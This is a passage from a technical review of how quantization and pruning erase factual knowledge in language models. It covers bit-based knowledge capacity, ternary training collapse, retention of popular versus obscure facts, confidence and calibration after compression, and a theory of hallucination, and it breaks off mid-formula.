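Measuring lost knowledge properly requires knowing what the parent model had learned. This is hard with real facts because nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in the training text or how easily a model could have guessed it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained small models from scratch on short biographies of fictional people, then calculated how many bits of that information each model stored.

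### Counting knowledge in bits

A program gives each invented person a name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. It draws every value at random from a list of known size and writes the values into ordinary sentences. A model can't infer one value from the others, so it has to store each one.

A value drawn from $n$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 n$ bits. The birth date combines one of 12 months, one of 28 days and one of 200 years, so it carries

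$$\log_2(12 \times 28 \times 200) = 3.58 + 4.81 + 7.64 \approx 16 \text{ bits}.$$

How much of this a model has learned depends on the probability it gives to the right date. A probability of 1 scores all 16 bits, and a probability of 1/4 scores 14. A model that gives all 67,200 dates equal probability scores zero. A model that gives the right date a probability of one in a million scores about −4 bits, because that is worse than guessing at random.

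The six attributes together carry 47.6 bits per person. The model also earns credit for learning which of 160 million possible names appear in the data. Knowledge capacity adds this up over all the people and divides by the size of the model:

$$R = \frac{N\left[(\log_2 N_0 - p_1\log_2 e) + (\log_2 S_0 - p_2\log_2 e)\right]}{P}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in the data, and $P$ is the number of parameters in the model, nearly all of them weights. $N_0$ and $S_0$ are the numbers of possible names and possible combinations of attributes. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how badly the model predicts a person's name and attributes. They are in nats, which use natural logarithms, and multiplying by $\log_2 e$ converts them to bits. Each bracket is therefore the information in the data minus the information the model hasn't learned.

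Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, the best models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact had appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. After some training on questions about half of the people, the models could use most of this knowledge to answer questions about the other half.

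They then quantized the finished models with the GPTQ-based package auto_gptq, using 1,000 biographies as calibration text. At 8 bits, capacity barely changed, even in models that already stored as much as they could. At 4 bits, it fell to 0.7 bits per parameter, a loss of about two thirds. In a variant of the data that let them adjust the values, the loss was especially large when the values came from longer lists or were longer strings.

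It makes sense that 8 bits are enough, since a model that stores 2 bits per parameter leaves most of a 16-bit weight unused. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How much do language models memorize?*, using random strings instead of biographies. Their small models stored 3.51 bits per parameter when trained at 16 bits and 3.83 at 32 bits, so doubling the precision added only 9 percent.

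By the same reasoning, a 4-bit weight could store 2 bits of knowledge. But ordinary training doesn't optimize weights to survive rounding to sixteen levels. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might need to be quantized during training.

### Rounding afterwards or training at low precision

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tested that suggestion on models with nominal sizes of 2.5 to 50 million parameters. They gave each model 2.25 bits of data per parameter, slightly more than it could hold. The 25-million-parameter model received data on 1.12 million people. They trained some models at 16 bits and quantized them afterwards, in groups of 64 weights, and trained others at low precision from the start. The lowest precision was ternary, in which each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale and so carries at most 1.58 bits.

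The table gives capacity in bits per parameter for models with 25 million parameters, where the 16-bit model reached 1.72. The last two columns differ in how the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, changes during training. A slow decay (the standard cosine schedule) lowers it throughout training, while a short cooldown keeps it at its peak for 90 percent of training and then lowers it quickly.

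| Precision | Round-to-nearest | AWQ | GPTQ | Trained at low precision, slow decay | Trained at low precision, short cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.710 | 1.672 | 1.674 | 1.593 | 1.684 |
| 4 bits | 0.136 | 0.122 | 0.142 | 0.999 | 1.229 |
| 3 bits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.551 | 0.898 |
| Ternary | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.155 | 0.412 |

The calibrated methods did barely better than round-to-nearest. A fourth method, which spaces its sixteen levels unevenly to suit weights that follow a bell curve, reached only 0.174 at 4 bits. Training at 4 bits preserved far more knowledge, so the 4-bit format can store it.

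For a fixed amount of memory, the relevant measure is knowledge per byte of nominal storage. When rounded after training, the 8-bit model holds about 1.7 bits of knowledge per byte and the 4-bit model holds less than 0.3. Allen-Zhu and Li's higher figure of 0.7 bits per parameter still gives only 1.4 bits per byte at 4 bits, compared with 2 at 8 bits. In these experiments, an 8-bit model would therefore store more facts than a 4-bit model with twice as many parameters. Training at 4 bits with a short cooldown reverses this, because the 4-bit model then holds about 2.5 bits per byte.

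Paudel and Sheshappanavar converted a trained 16-bit model to ternary precision and continued training it. The model lost about 90 percent of its knowledge within 25 exposures and ended near 0.4, no better than a ternary model trained from scratch.

A real model shows a similar pattern. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) converted Qwen3.5-0.8B to ternary weights with 72 million tokens of further training, which is a very small amount. They then trained a simple classifier to read the answers to MMLU exam questions from the model's internal activations. The classifier was right 43.8 percent of the time with the original model and 26.2 percent with the ternary copy, while guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On a test of physical common sense, the original scored 69.0 percent and the copy still scored 60.7 percent. Malik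 and colleagues attribute the damage to both the coarse weights and the short retraining.

### Knowledge gained and then lost

With the slow decay, larger ternary models appeared to keep a smaller share of the knowledge held by a 16-bit model trained on the same data.

| Ternary models | 2.5M | 10M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, slow decay | 0.364 | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| Retention, short cooldown | – | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
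| Perplexity relative to 16 bits, slow decay | 1.39× | 1.41× | 1.58× | 2.88× |

The rise in perplexity was a poor guide to how far retention fell. Between 10 and 25 million parameters, retention dropped by more than half while the perplexity ratio rose only from 1.41 to 1.58. Still, a 40 percent rise in perplexity is large compared with the 5 percent that 4-bit round-to-nearest adds to Llama-2-7B's perplexity, and at 50 million parameters the ratio reached 2.88.

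Paudel and Sheshappanavar also measured capacity during training. The 25-million-parameter ternary models reached about 0.34 bits per parameter, then lost most of that capacity as the learning rate fell. To test whether the falling rate itself caused this loss, the researchers continued training models that had not yet collapsed, holding the learning rate constant at various levels. All eight runs held between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed, after 170 to 410 exposures. Training stays near this range for about 230 exposures during the slow decay but only about 23 during the short cooldown, which explains why the cooldown avoids the collapse. Returning collapsed models to the original safe rate for 250 exposures did not restore their scores.

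The problem was in the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into logits. None of the 25-million-parameter ternary models examined learned people's birth months, so training kept changing the part of the matrix that predicts them. In one run, the largest month logit grew from 431 to 11,879, so the model assigned extremely high probability to what was still a guess. Removing the month from the biographies, or making it predictable from the person's first name, prevented the collapse. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar replaced the whole birth date with an unrelated tag that the model could not learn, the low scores returned. Using a learning rate ten times smaller for only the output head also prevented the collapse in models trained from scratch.

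### What a score of zero means

This explanation raises the question of whether the models lost any stored knowledge. The table compares one ternary model before and after its collapse. Losses are in nats, and lower is better.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, bits per parameter | 0.338 | 0.117 |
| Loss on birth month (guessing: 2.48) | 2.58 | 7.21 |
| Loss on birth day | 3.20 | 3.17 |
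| Loss on birth year | 2.97 | 2.72 |
| Right birth year as first choice | 32.2% | 36.2% |
| Loss on birth city | 4.59 | 4.39 |

The collapsed model predicts birth years and cities slightly better than before. Its capacity score fell by two thirds because it began assigning high probability to the wrong birth month, and it had never stored the correct one.

The scoring formula makes that one fault look like the loss of all six attributes. Paudel and Sheshappanavar add up the bits for the six attributes and replace a negative total with zero, a step that Allen-Zhu and Li's definition does not include. Before the collapse, the attributes contributed about 5.2 bits per person and the name about 3. The extra loss on the month is 6.7 bits, enough to cancel everything the model knew about the other attributes. The remaining score of 0.117 is almost exactly what the name alone would contribute.

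The size of the measured collapse depends on the scoring method. Setting a floor for each attribute separately raises retention at 50 million parameters from 0.058 to 0.109. At 25 million, a measure based on the method of Morris and colleagues shows no collapse, with 0.567 for collapsed models and 0.557 for an intact one. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much of the collapse is lost knowledge. The result with the short cooldown is better supported. In that setting, ternary models hold about a quarter of what 16-bit models hold at all three sizes tested, and all three scoring methods agree on this at 25 and 50 million parameters.

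The zeros for 3-bit quantization after training need the same caution. A score of 0.000 means the model's probabilities for the right names and attributes were, in total, no better than guessing. The model might still put the right answer first for some people while being badly wrong about others. The 4-bit scores of 0.12 to 0.14 are also hard to interpret. Perfect knowledge of the names alone would score 0.29 in this model, so the 4-bit scores could come entirely from names, with the attribute total cut to zero. The 4-bit copies were clearly badly damaged, but finding out how many facts they could still produce would require counting their correct answers.

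In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured recall by counting answers. They trained models from scratch with simulated 4-bit arithmetic in NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, using biographies of invented people who each appeared between 1 and 256 times. To match the recall of its 16-bit counterpart, the main model, with about 40 million parameters, needed 1.32 times as many exposures per fact when the data were all biographies and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed into web text. Validation loss differed by only 0.5 and 2 percent, respectively. The factors were still 1.26 and 1.30 when both models ran with 16-bit arithmetic at test time, so most of the deficit came from training. The 4-bit model learned more slowly, but its learning did not collapse. One difference that may matter is that Lu and Zhang kept the output head at 32 bits, whereas Paudel and Sheshappanavar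 quantized theirs to 4.

### Why the two biography studies disagree at 4 bits

Both studies found that 8-bit precision destroyed almost no stored knowledge. For models quantized to 4 bits after training, Allen-Zhu and Li report 0.7 bits per parameter, about 35 percent of the original, while Paudel and Sheshappanavar report 0.14 with GPTQ, or 8 percent. The choice of method can't explain the difference, because both studies used versions of GPTQ. The cut at zero can't explain it either, because it can only raise a score.

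The results most likely differ because the models were filled to different degrees. Allen-Zhu and Li's 0.7 is the best result over many combinations of model size and number of people. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later paper in the same series, explains that measuring capacity requires varying both. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's 0.14 comes from a single model given more data than it could hold. Both results would be correct if a model taught only 0.8 bits per parameter kept 0.7 after rounding, while one filled to its limit kept 0.14. Allen-Zhu and Li also mention that removing the last layer of a nearly full model destroyed much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. Facts stored this densely depend on many weights, so errors in any of them can do damage.

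The output head may also contribute. The auto_gptq package normally leaves it and the embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into activations, at 16 bits. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe both as 4-bit in all their low-precision models. If even the 8-bit copies have a 4-bit head and embedding, rounding these two matrices can't do much harm, because the 8-bit copies lost almost nothing. Quantizing the same models at several loads, with and without a 16-bit head, would separate the two explanations.

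### Why large models lose less

Llama-3.1-8B's test scores at 4 bits don't show the large loss of knowledge that these figures would imply. If the figures applied directly to a deployed model, it would lose about two thirds of its knowledge, or even more. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations by Kurtic and colleagues of Llama-3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Storing weights and activations as 8-bit integers lowered scores by 1 to 3 percent, and 4-bit weights did about as well in many tests. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025), which tested recall of real facts, also found only modest losses, which were larger in small models.

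Part of the difference comes from the tests, because a multiple-choice answer counts as right if the correct option has the highest probability. If that option's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while each of the other three rises to 0.2, the score doesn't change, although capacity calculated with the formula would fall by 1.2 bits. Exam questions also tend to cover widely taught material. Ning and colleagues found that quantization preserved broad exam knowledge more reliably than knowledge tied to particular roles.

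The facts also differ, because nothing else in the data supports an invented birth date, while a capital city appears in many contexts. The model can recall the birth date only from exactly what it stored, but related facts help it reconstruct the capital.

A third possible reason is spare capacity. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also trained ternary models on only 371,000 people, regardless of model size. Retention rose to 0.49 at 25 million parameters and 0.78 at 50 million. With the short cooldown, a 25-million-parameter model stored about the same number of bits under either load. Retention rose because that amount was a larger share of a smaller total, not because the ternary weights had become better at storage. These models were trained at low precision, so the experiment does not show that spare capacity protects a model quantized after training.

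It is also unclear how much spare capacity a deployed model has. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. But models learn from far more text than that, and their weights also have to hold grammar and reasoning skills. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on obscure facts and found that scores rose steadily with the number of parameters. Newer models did not detectably outperform older ones of the same size. These results would be expected if storage space limits how many rare facts a model can learn.

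*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that quantization does more harm to models trained on more text, and suggests that weights holding more information are easier to damage. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute this result in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They used GPTQ to quantize hundreds of checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits, taken from the training of models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens and then jumped when the learning rate fell. The small models they trained themselves, on 10 to 100 billion tokens, all ended with similar damage. They conclude that the earlier study attributed an effect of the learning rate to the amount of data. Both studies mainly measured loss on ordinary text, which is a poor measure of how well a model retains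 rare facts.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary one, although it used just 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time. Li found that total parameter count predicts recall better than the number of parameters used per token. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) suggests, as an inference, that this larger total capacity helped a mixture-of-experts model keep the meanings of rare words after heavy GGUF quantization. Allen-Zhu and Li did not quantize any model of this type.

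The best evidence that redundancy protects facts in real models comes from comparing several models' answers. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested four models with their activations rounded to 4 bits. Each model lost 43 to 51 percent of the correct answers that it alone had given before rounding, but only 6 to 9 percent of those that all four had given.

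## Which facts are lost first, and does the model know it?

Wu and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 9 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and found that compression mostly erased well-known facts before obscure ones. If redundancy protected facts, the obscure ones should have gone first, because a famous person's birthplace appears in thousands of training documents and a minor composer's in only a few.

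Wu and colleagues used two sets of questions. PopQA has about 14,000 questions generated from the public database Wikidata, and it includes the number of times people viewed each subject's Wikipedia page. Wu and colleagues sorted these questions by page views and divided them into three equal groups, called head (the most viewed), middle and tail. Head-to-Tail has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general knowledge. Its creators grouped the questions by signals such as ratings and page traffic. The models had to answer from memory, and a reply counted as right if it contained an accepted answer. Wu and colleagues compressed each of the three models with 35 different settings, which produced 105 compressed copies.

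Even mild compression made Llama lose many correct answers. The table shows the share of questions the original model answered correctly that each compressed copy got wrong. ShortGPT removes whole layers.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Lost on PopQA (%) | Lost on Head-to-Tail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 22.6 | 26.5 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0 | 46.7 |
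| GPTQ, 2-bit | 97.3 | 99.8 |

The paper's printed formula for this loss rate divides by all the questions in a group, but the figures make sense only as shares of the questions the parent answered correctly. The Llama parent answers 26.0 percent of PopQA correctly, so a compressed copy cannot lose correct answers on 35 percent of all questions. The 22.3 percent loss for 4-bit GPTQ is therefore about 5.8 percent of all questions.

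Not all of this is lost knowledge, since repeated runs by Kübler and colleagues suggested that many flips affect answers that were already unsteady in the parent model. The loss also varies widely between methods, with the mildest setting of each losing between 7.5 and 56.5 percent of the correct PopQA answers across all three models.

Head questions generally remained the most accurate group until the copies collapsed, but they lost a larger share of their score than tail questions did. On PopQA, retention was higher for the tail than for the head in 104 of the 105 copies. The difference was small at 4 bits with the calibrated methods GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant, where each group's retention was within 5.3 percentage points of the overall figure. At 50 percent sparsity, tail retention was 17 to 28 points above the overall figure and head retention was 1 to 14 points below it. The pattern was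 weaker on Head-to-Tail, where the tail had higher retention in 82 of the 105 copies.

Wu and colleagues found little earlier work on this question. They cite *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and say most existing research tests one method at one bit width and measures only accuracy. Their comparison is much broader, but their results depend heavily on how they express the loss.

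### Points lost and shares lost

Suppose a test has 1,000 head questions and 1,000 tail questions. In each group, the compressed copy misses a fifth of the questions the parent got right and correctly answers 18 that the parent got wrong.

| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, parent | 450 | 150 |
| Lost | 90 | 30 |
| Gained | 18 | 18 |
| Right answers, copy | 378 | 138 |
| Fall in accuracy (points) | 7.2 | 1.2 |
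| Share of right answers lost | 20% | 20% |
| Retention | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Accuracy falls six times as far on the head questions, though the copy still answers many more of them correctly. Retention is better for the tail, even though the copy lost the same share of right answers in both groups. The difference comes entirely from the 18 gains, which count for more against a starting total of 150 than against 450. If the parent gets $K$ questions in a group right, and the copy loses $b$ of them and gains $c$ others, then

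$$R = 1 - \frac{b}{K} + \frac{c}{K}.$$

The loss rate is $b/K$. The last term can be large when $K$ is small, so a low starting score can make retention look better than the loss rate implies.

This seems to have happened on Head-to-Tail. The tail had better retention in 82 copies, but the head had the higher loss rate in only 48. So in at least 34 copies, the tail kept more of its score while losing at least as large a share of its correct answers, which suggests that those copies gained correct answers to other tail questions. Such gains cannot explain the PopQA result, because the head also had the higher loss rate there in 93 of the 105 copies. When ShortGPT removed 5 percent of Llama's layers, the copy lost 19 percent of its correct tail answers and 38 to 40 percent of those in the other two groups.

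Lucky guesses may explain some of the remaining difference. A model asked which sport an obscure Brazilian athlete plays can answer "football" and often be right without having learned anything about that person. The guess relies on a general pattern, which compression is less likely to damage than a single stored fact. If guesses make up a larger share of the right answers in the tail, compression will make fewer of those answers wrong. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it with questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as exact dates.

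PopQA also ranks questions by how popular their subject is, rather than by how well known the fact is. A question about the producer of a famous film counts as "head knowledge" because many people look up the film, even if few could name the producer. Some of the lost head knowledge may therefore be obscure facts about famous subjects.

### Exam knowledge and knowledge of characters

Ning and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that broad exam knowledge usually survives compression better than long-tail knowledge. They compared C-Eval, a set of 13,948 multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese, with RoleEval, which has 6,000 questions in Chinese and English about real people and fictional characters. They treat RoleEval as a test of long-tail knowledge.

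Their scores for quantized models support this, though the differences are mostly small. Of 17 copies quantized to 4 bits, 15 kept a larger share of their C-Eval score than of their score on the Chinese RoleEval questions, typically by 1 to 3 percentage points. The difference was largest for Llama-3.1-8B quantized with GPTQ, which kept 95 percent of its C-Eval score and 85 percent of its RoleEval score.

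The results for 2:4 pruning depend on whether the calculation allows for guessing. The right-hand columns subtract 25 points from every score before calculating retention, which assumes that every question on both tests has four options. The lowest RoleEval scores, about 27 percent, are consistent with that assumption.

| 2:4 sparsity | C-Eval retention | RoleEval retention | C-Eval, less guessing | RoleEval, less guessing |
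|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-16B | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

Without the correction for guessing, C-Eval scores hold up clearly better than RoleEval scores in only three of the six models. With it, they hold up better in five. The parent models score lower on RoleEval, so guessing makes up more of their scores there, and uncorrected retention understates the damage more. The correction therefore strengthens Ning and colleagues' conclusion.

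Their result and the PopQA result can both be true because the tests compare different things. Wu and colleagues compared famous subjects with obscure ones, using the same kind of question for both and requiring the model to answer from memory. Ning and colleagues compared widely taught material with details about particular characters. They split their RoleEval scores by language, not by each character's fame, so the scores can't show whether the model lost more facts about obscure characters than famous ones. On an exam, a model may also rule out wrong options by reasoning, even if it couldn't have produced the answer without them. A direct comparison would sort facts by how often each appears in the training text, then ask about the same facts with and without answer options.

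### Words that small models use but cannot define

Evidence that rare knowledge is lost first is stronger for small models at very low precision. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports tests of 27 published GGUF models, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, on 429 rare English words such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". The models had to write three sentences containing a given word and, in a separate task, define the word in one sentence. The table gives the percentage of successes at 16 bits and at Q2_K.

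| Model | Included the word, 16-bit | Included, Q2_K | Defined it correctly, 16-bit | Defined, Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91 | 89 | 84 | 48 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 97 | 93 | 72 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89 | 58 | 82 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78 | 53 | 87 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96 | 92 | 89 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 91 | 90 | 87 |

At 16 bits, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. Its Q2_K copy replied that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but still used it in a fluent sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". That sentence passed because the test checks only that the word appears, and the model can copy the word from the prompt. The pruned models of Jaiswal and colleagues showed a similar contrast between reading supplied text and recalling facts.

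Defining a word is harder than copying it, so the test also needed a comparison with common words. The Q2_K copy of Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 44 percent of its score on the rare words and 12 percent on 100 common words, and the drop on common words was not statistically significant. Within the rare set, the losses were greatest for the rarest words. Of the words this model had defined correctly at 16 bits, the copy could no longer define 57 percent in the rarest third and 37 percent in the least rare third. Six of the seven models below 2 billion weights that had a Q2_K version showed the same pattern.

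These figures count only words that the model had defined correctly before quantization, so gains on other words cannot affect them. An obscure word's definition is also much harder to guess than an athlete's sport. The figures come from automatic scoring against a list of accepted synonyms, but two language-model judges also graded every definition. Using the main judge's grades instead would change each loss in models below 2 billion weights by at most 8 percentage points.

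*Saying, Not Knowing* reconciles its results with those of Wu and colleagues by noting that a word's frequency is different from a subject's popularity, and that models with 8 to 9 billion weights kept their definitions well in both tests of rare words. The damage was concentrated in small models compressed below 4 bits. At Q4_K_M, no model in the main set with at least 1 billion weights lost a significant share of its definitions, though a separate conversion of Llama-3.2-1B lost 5 percent. The two smallest models, with 0.35 and 0.5 billion weights, lost 12.5 and 7.6 percent.

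Perplexity did not show which models' definition scores had fallen most. At Q2_K, it rose by 45 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 48 percent for Granite-4.0-H-1B, but Qwen's definition score fell by only 4 percent, while Granite's fell by 44 percent. Perplexity did show that one file was broken, the Q2_K version of Qwen2.5-3B, which had a perplexity of 21,797 and produced strings of digits.

### Do facts go before other abilities?

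von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, found that knowledge scores generally survived better than reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction following. Their knowledge score averages retention over multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and two tests of common sense. For reasoning, they used mathematics and difficult science questions. The table shows retention in percent for some of their copies. Minitron-Width combines structured pruning with distillation.

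| Model and method | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ 4-bit | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ 4-bit | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda 50% | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda 2:4 | 61.1 | 51.7 | 30.7 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron-Width | 95.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ 4-bit | 99.1 | 96.1 | 99.1 | 91.1 |
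| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda 50% | 90.4 | 92.9 | 79.2 | 84.4 |

The results for Llama suggest that compression can damage mathematical reasoning before factual knowledge. With 4-bit GPTQ, its MMLU score stayed at 61.4 percent, while its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76.8 to 71.6 percent. On the harder problems in MATH-500, it fell from 30.2 to 19.8 percent. One wrong step in a long calculation can make the final answer wrong. Qwen lost much less under the same method, so which abilities decline first also depends on the model.

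Guessing accounts for much of the factual knowledge that heavily pruned models appear to retain. Llama's MMLU score under 2:4 Wanda was 27.6 percent, only slightly above chance. Its retention on that test was 0.45, but subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both the original and pruned scores lowers it to 0.07. Retention was 0.06 on the school mathematics problems, where the model has to write the answer. On these two tests, the pruned model had lost nearly all its measurable knowledge as well as its ability to calculate. With scattered 50 percent sparsity, the correction narrows the gap between the tests but does not close it, leaving retention at 0.43 on MMLU and 0.25 on mathematics.

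Multiple-choice scores can also hide losses of recall after mild quantization. Under 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B kept its full MMLU score, but Wu and colleagues found that it lost 22 percent of its correct answers on PopQA. Both results can be true because MMLU supplies the answer options, and newly correct answers can offset lost ones in its average. To find out whether facts or reasoning suffer first, researchers would need to count lost answers on tests of each and have the model write its answers on both.

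von Rad and colleagues suggest that developers may have favoured knowledge unintentionally by judging compression methods on tests such as MMLU. A method that did badly on those tests would have been less likely to catch on. One of their experiments fits this explanation. The calibration text for SparseGPT normally comes from the web. When they used reasoning problems instead, the pruned Llama's score on school mathematics rose from 36.9 to 55 percent, while its knowledge scores held up. Some of the ordering may therefore come from how people design and calibrate compression methods, not from any special durability of facts.

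### Confidence in wrong answers

A user could work around lost knowledge if the model were less confident in the answers it had just started getting wrong. Wu and colleagues checked this by measuring the probability that a model gave to its own reply. For a question $x$ and a reply of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, they calculated

$$\mathrm{Conf} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}.$$

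This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so longer replies don't automatically get lower scores. But a high token probability doesn't necessarily mean the answer is likely to be right. Wu and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the questions to convert the raw scores into estimated chances of being right, then used the rest for their measurements. After this step, about half of the replies with a confidence of 0.5 should be correct.

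Llama's median confidence in its newly wrong PopQA answers was between 0.46 and 0.60 at the three mild settings.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PopQA | Tail | Middle | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

These figures show that low confidence would be a poor warning sign of newly wrong answers. The Llama parent answers only 26 percent of PopQA correctly, so a confidence of 0.5 marks a reply as better than average for this test. A user who discarded the least confident replies would throw away many others before reaching most of the newly wrong ones. The figures do not by themselves prove that the copies were overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.5 each will get about 50 of them wrong.

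Heavier compression lowered confidence in some cases but not in others. For Llama with GPTQ, median confidence in lost tail answers fell from 0.50 at 4 bits to 0.38 at 3 bits and 0.03 at 2 bits, where hardly any correct answers remained. OmniQuant at 2 bits also left Llama with almost no correct answers, but the median stayed around 0.4. When ShortGPT removed 15 percent of Qwen3-8B's layers instead of 10 percent, the loss rate on PopQA rose from 58 to 61 percent, and median confidence in the lost tail answers rose from 0.62 to 0.72.

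In 55 of the 105 copies on PopQA, and 78 of the 105 on Head-to-Tail, median confidence was higher for lost answers about famous (head) subjects than for lost answers about obscure (tail) ones.

### Why calibration can improve in a broken model

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It sorts replies into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

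$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\right|,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of replies in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total. Lower is better, and zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

A model that is almost always wrong can still have a low ECE if its confidence is also very low. Suppose a parent model gives half its replies a confidence of 0.10 and gets 8 percent of those right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.50 and gets 44 percent right. Its accuracy is 26 percent and its ECE is 0.04. A collapsed copy gives every reply a confidence of 0.03 and gets 1 percent right, which halves the ECE to 0.02 even though the copy has lost nearly all its ability to answer.

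Wu and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than the parent model's in 100 of the 105 compressed copies on PopQA and in 95 on Head-to-Tail. The changes were small, ranging on PopQA from a fall of 2.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.4. Some of the largest improvements were in copies whose accuracy and confidence had both collapsed.

This is probably partly because Wu and colleagues fitted a new conversion from raw scores to estimated chances for each compressed copy, which corrects much of the mismatch that ECE is supposed to detect. Part of the remaining mismatch is sampling error, which shrinks as accuracy approaches zero. For a bin of a given size, the typical sampling error is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, so it is more than four times larger at 26 percent accuracy than at 1 percent.

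Even without a collapse, a model can have a low ECE when its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 26 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.26 has an ECE of zero.

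## Do compressed models hallucinate more?

Wu and colleagues counted both false answers and "I don't know" replies as lost answers, so their loss rates do not show how often compression leads to hallucinations.

The effect depends on whether the model contradicts facts about the world or a text that the user supplied. When models answer from memory, 4-bit quantization has sharply increased factual hallucinations in some small models, while most larger ones have changed less. The evidence is mixed for contradictions of a supplied text. One study found fewer hallucinations in summaries after pruning, and a later one found more.

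### Why lost knowledge leads to false answers

A model declines to answer only if words such as "I don't know" score higher than every possible answer. If a question asks for the name of a town and compression lowers the score of the correct one, the new top choice is likely to be another town rather than "I don't know".

Information theory gives a more general reason. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model with limited memory that has to tell facts from false claims. Out of a huge set of plausible claims, a small, randomly chosen share are facts and the rest are false. The training data contain no errors. Knowing whether one claim is true doesn't help the model judge another, so it can only memorize.

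For each claim, the model gives a confidence $x$ between 0 and 1 that the claim is a fact. Its penalty is $-\ln x$ if the claim is a fact and $-\ln(1-x)$ if it is false. The memory budget, $b$, is the number of bits of information about the facts that the weights hold, divided by the number of facts. (It has nothing to do with the bit width of the weights.) In the limit where facts are a vanishing share of all claims, the smallest budget that achieves given average penalties is

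$$b = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N),$$

with logarithms to base 2. Here $\mu_K$ is the distribution of confidence over facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution over false claims, and the model chooses the pair that needs the least memory.

Guo and Li prove that only one pattern is optimal. The model gives every fact the same confidence and most false claims a confidence of zero. But it gives a share $q$ of the false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts, where

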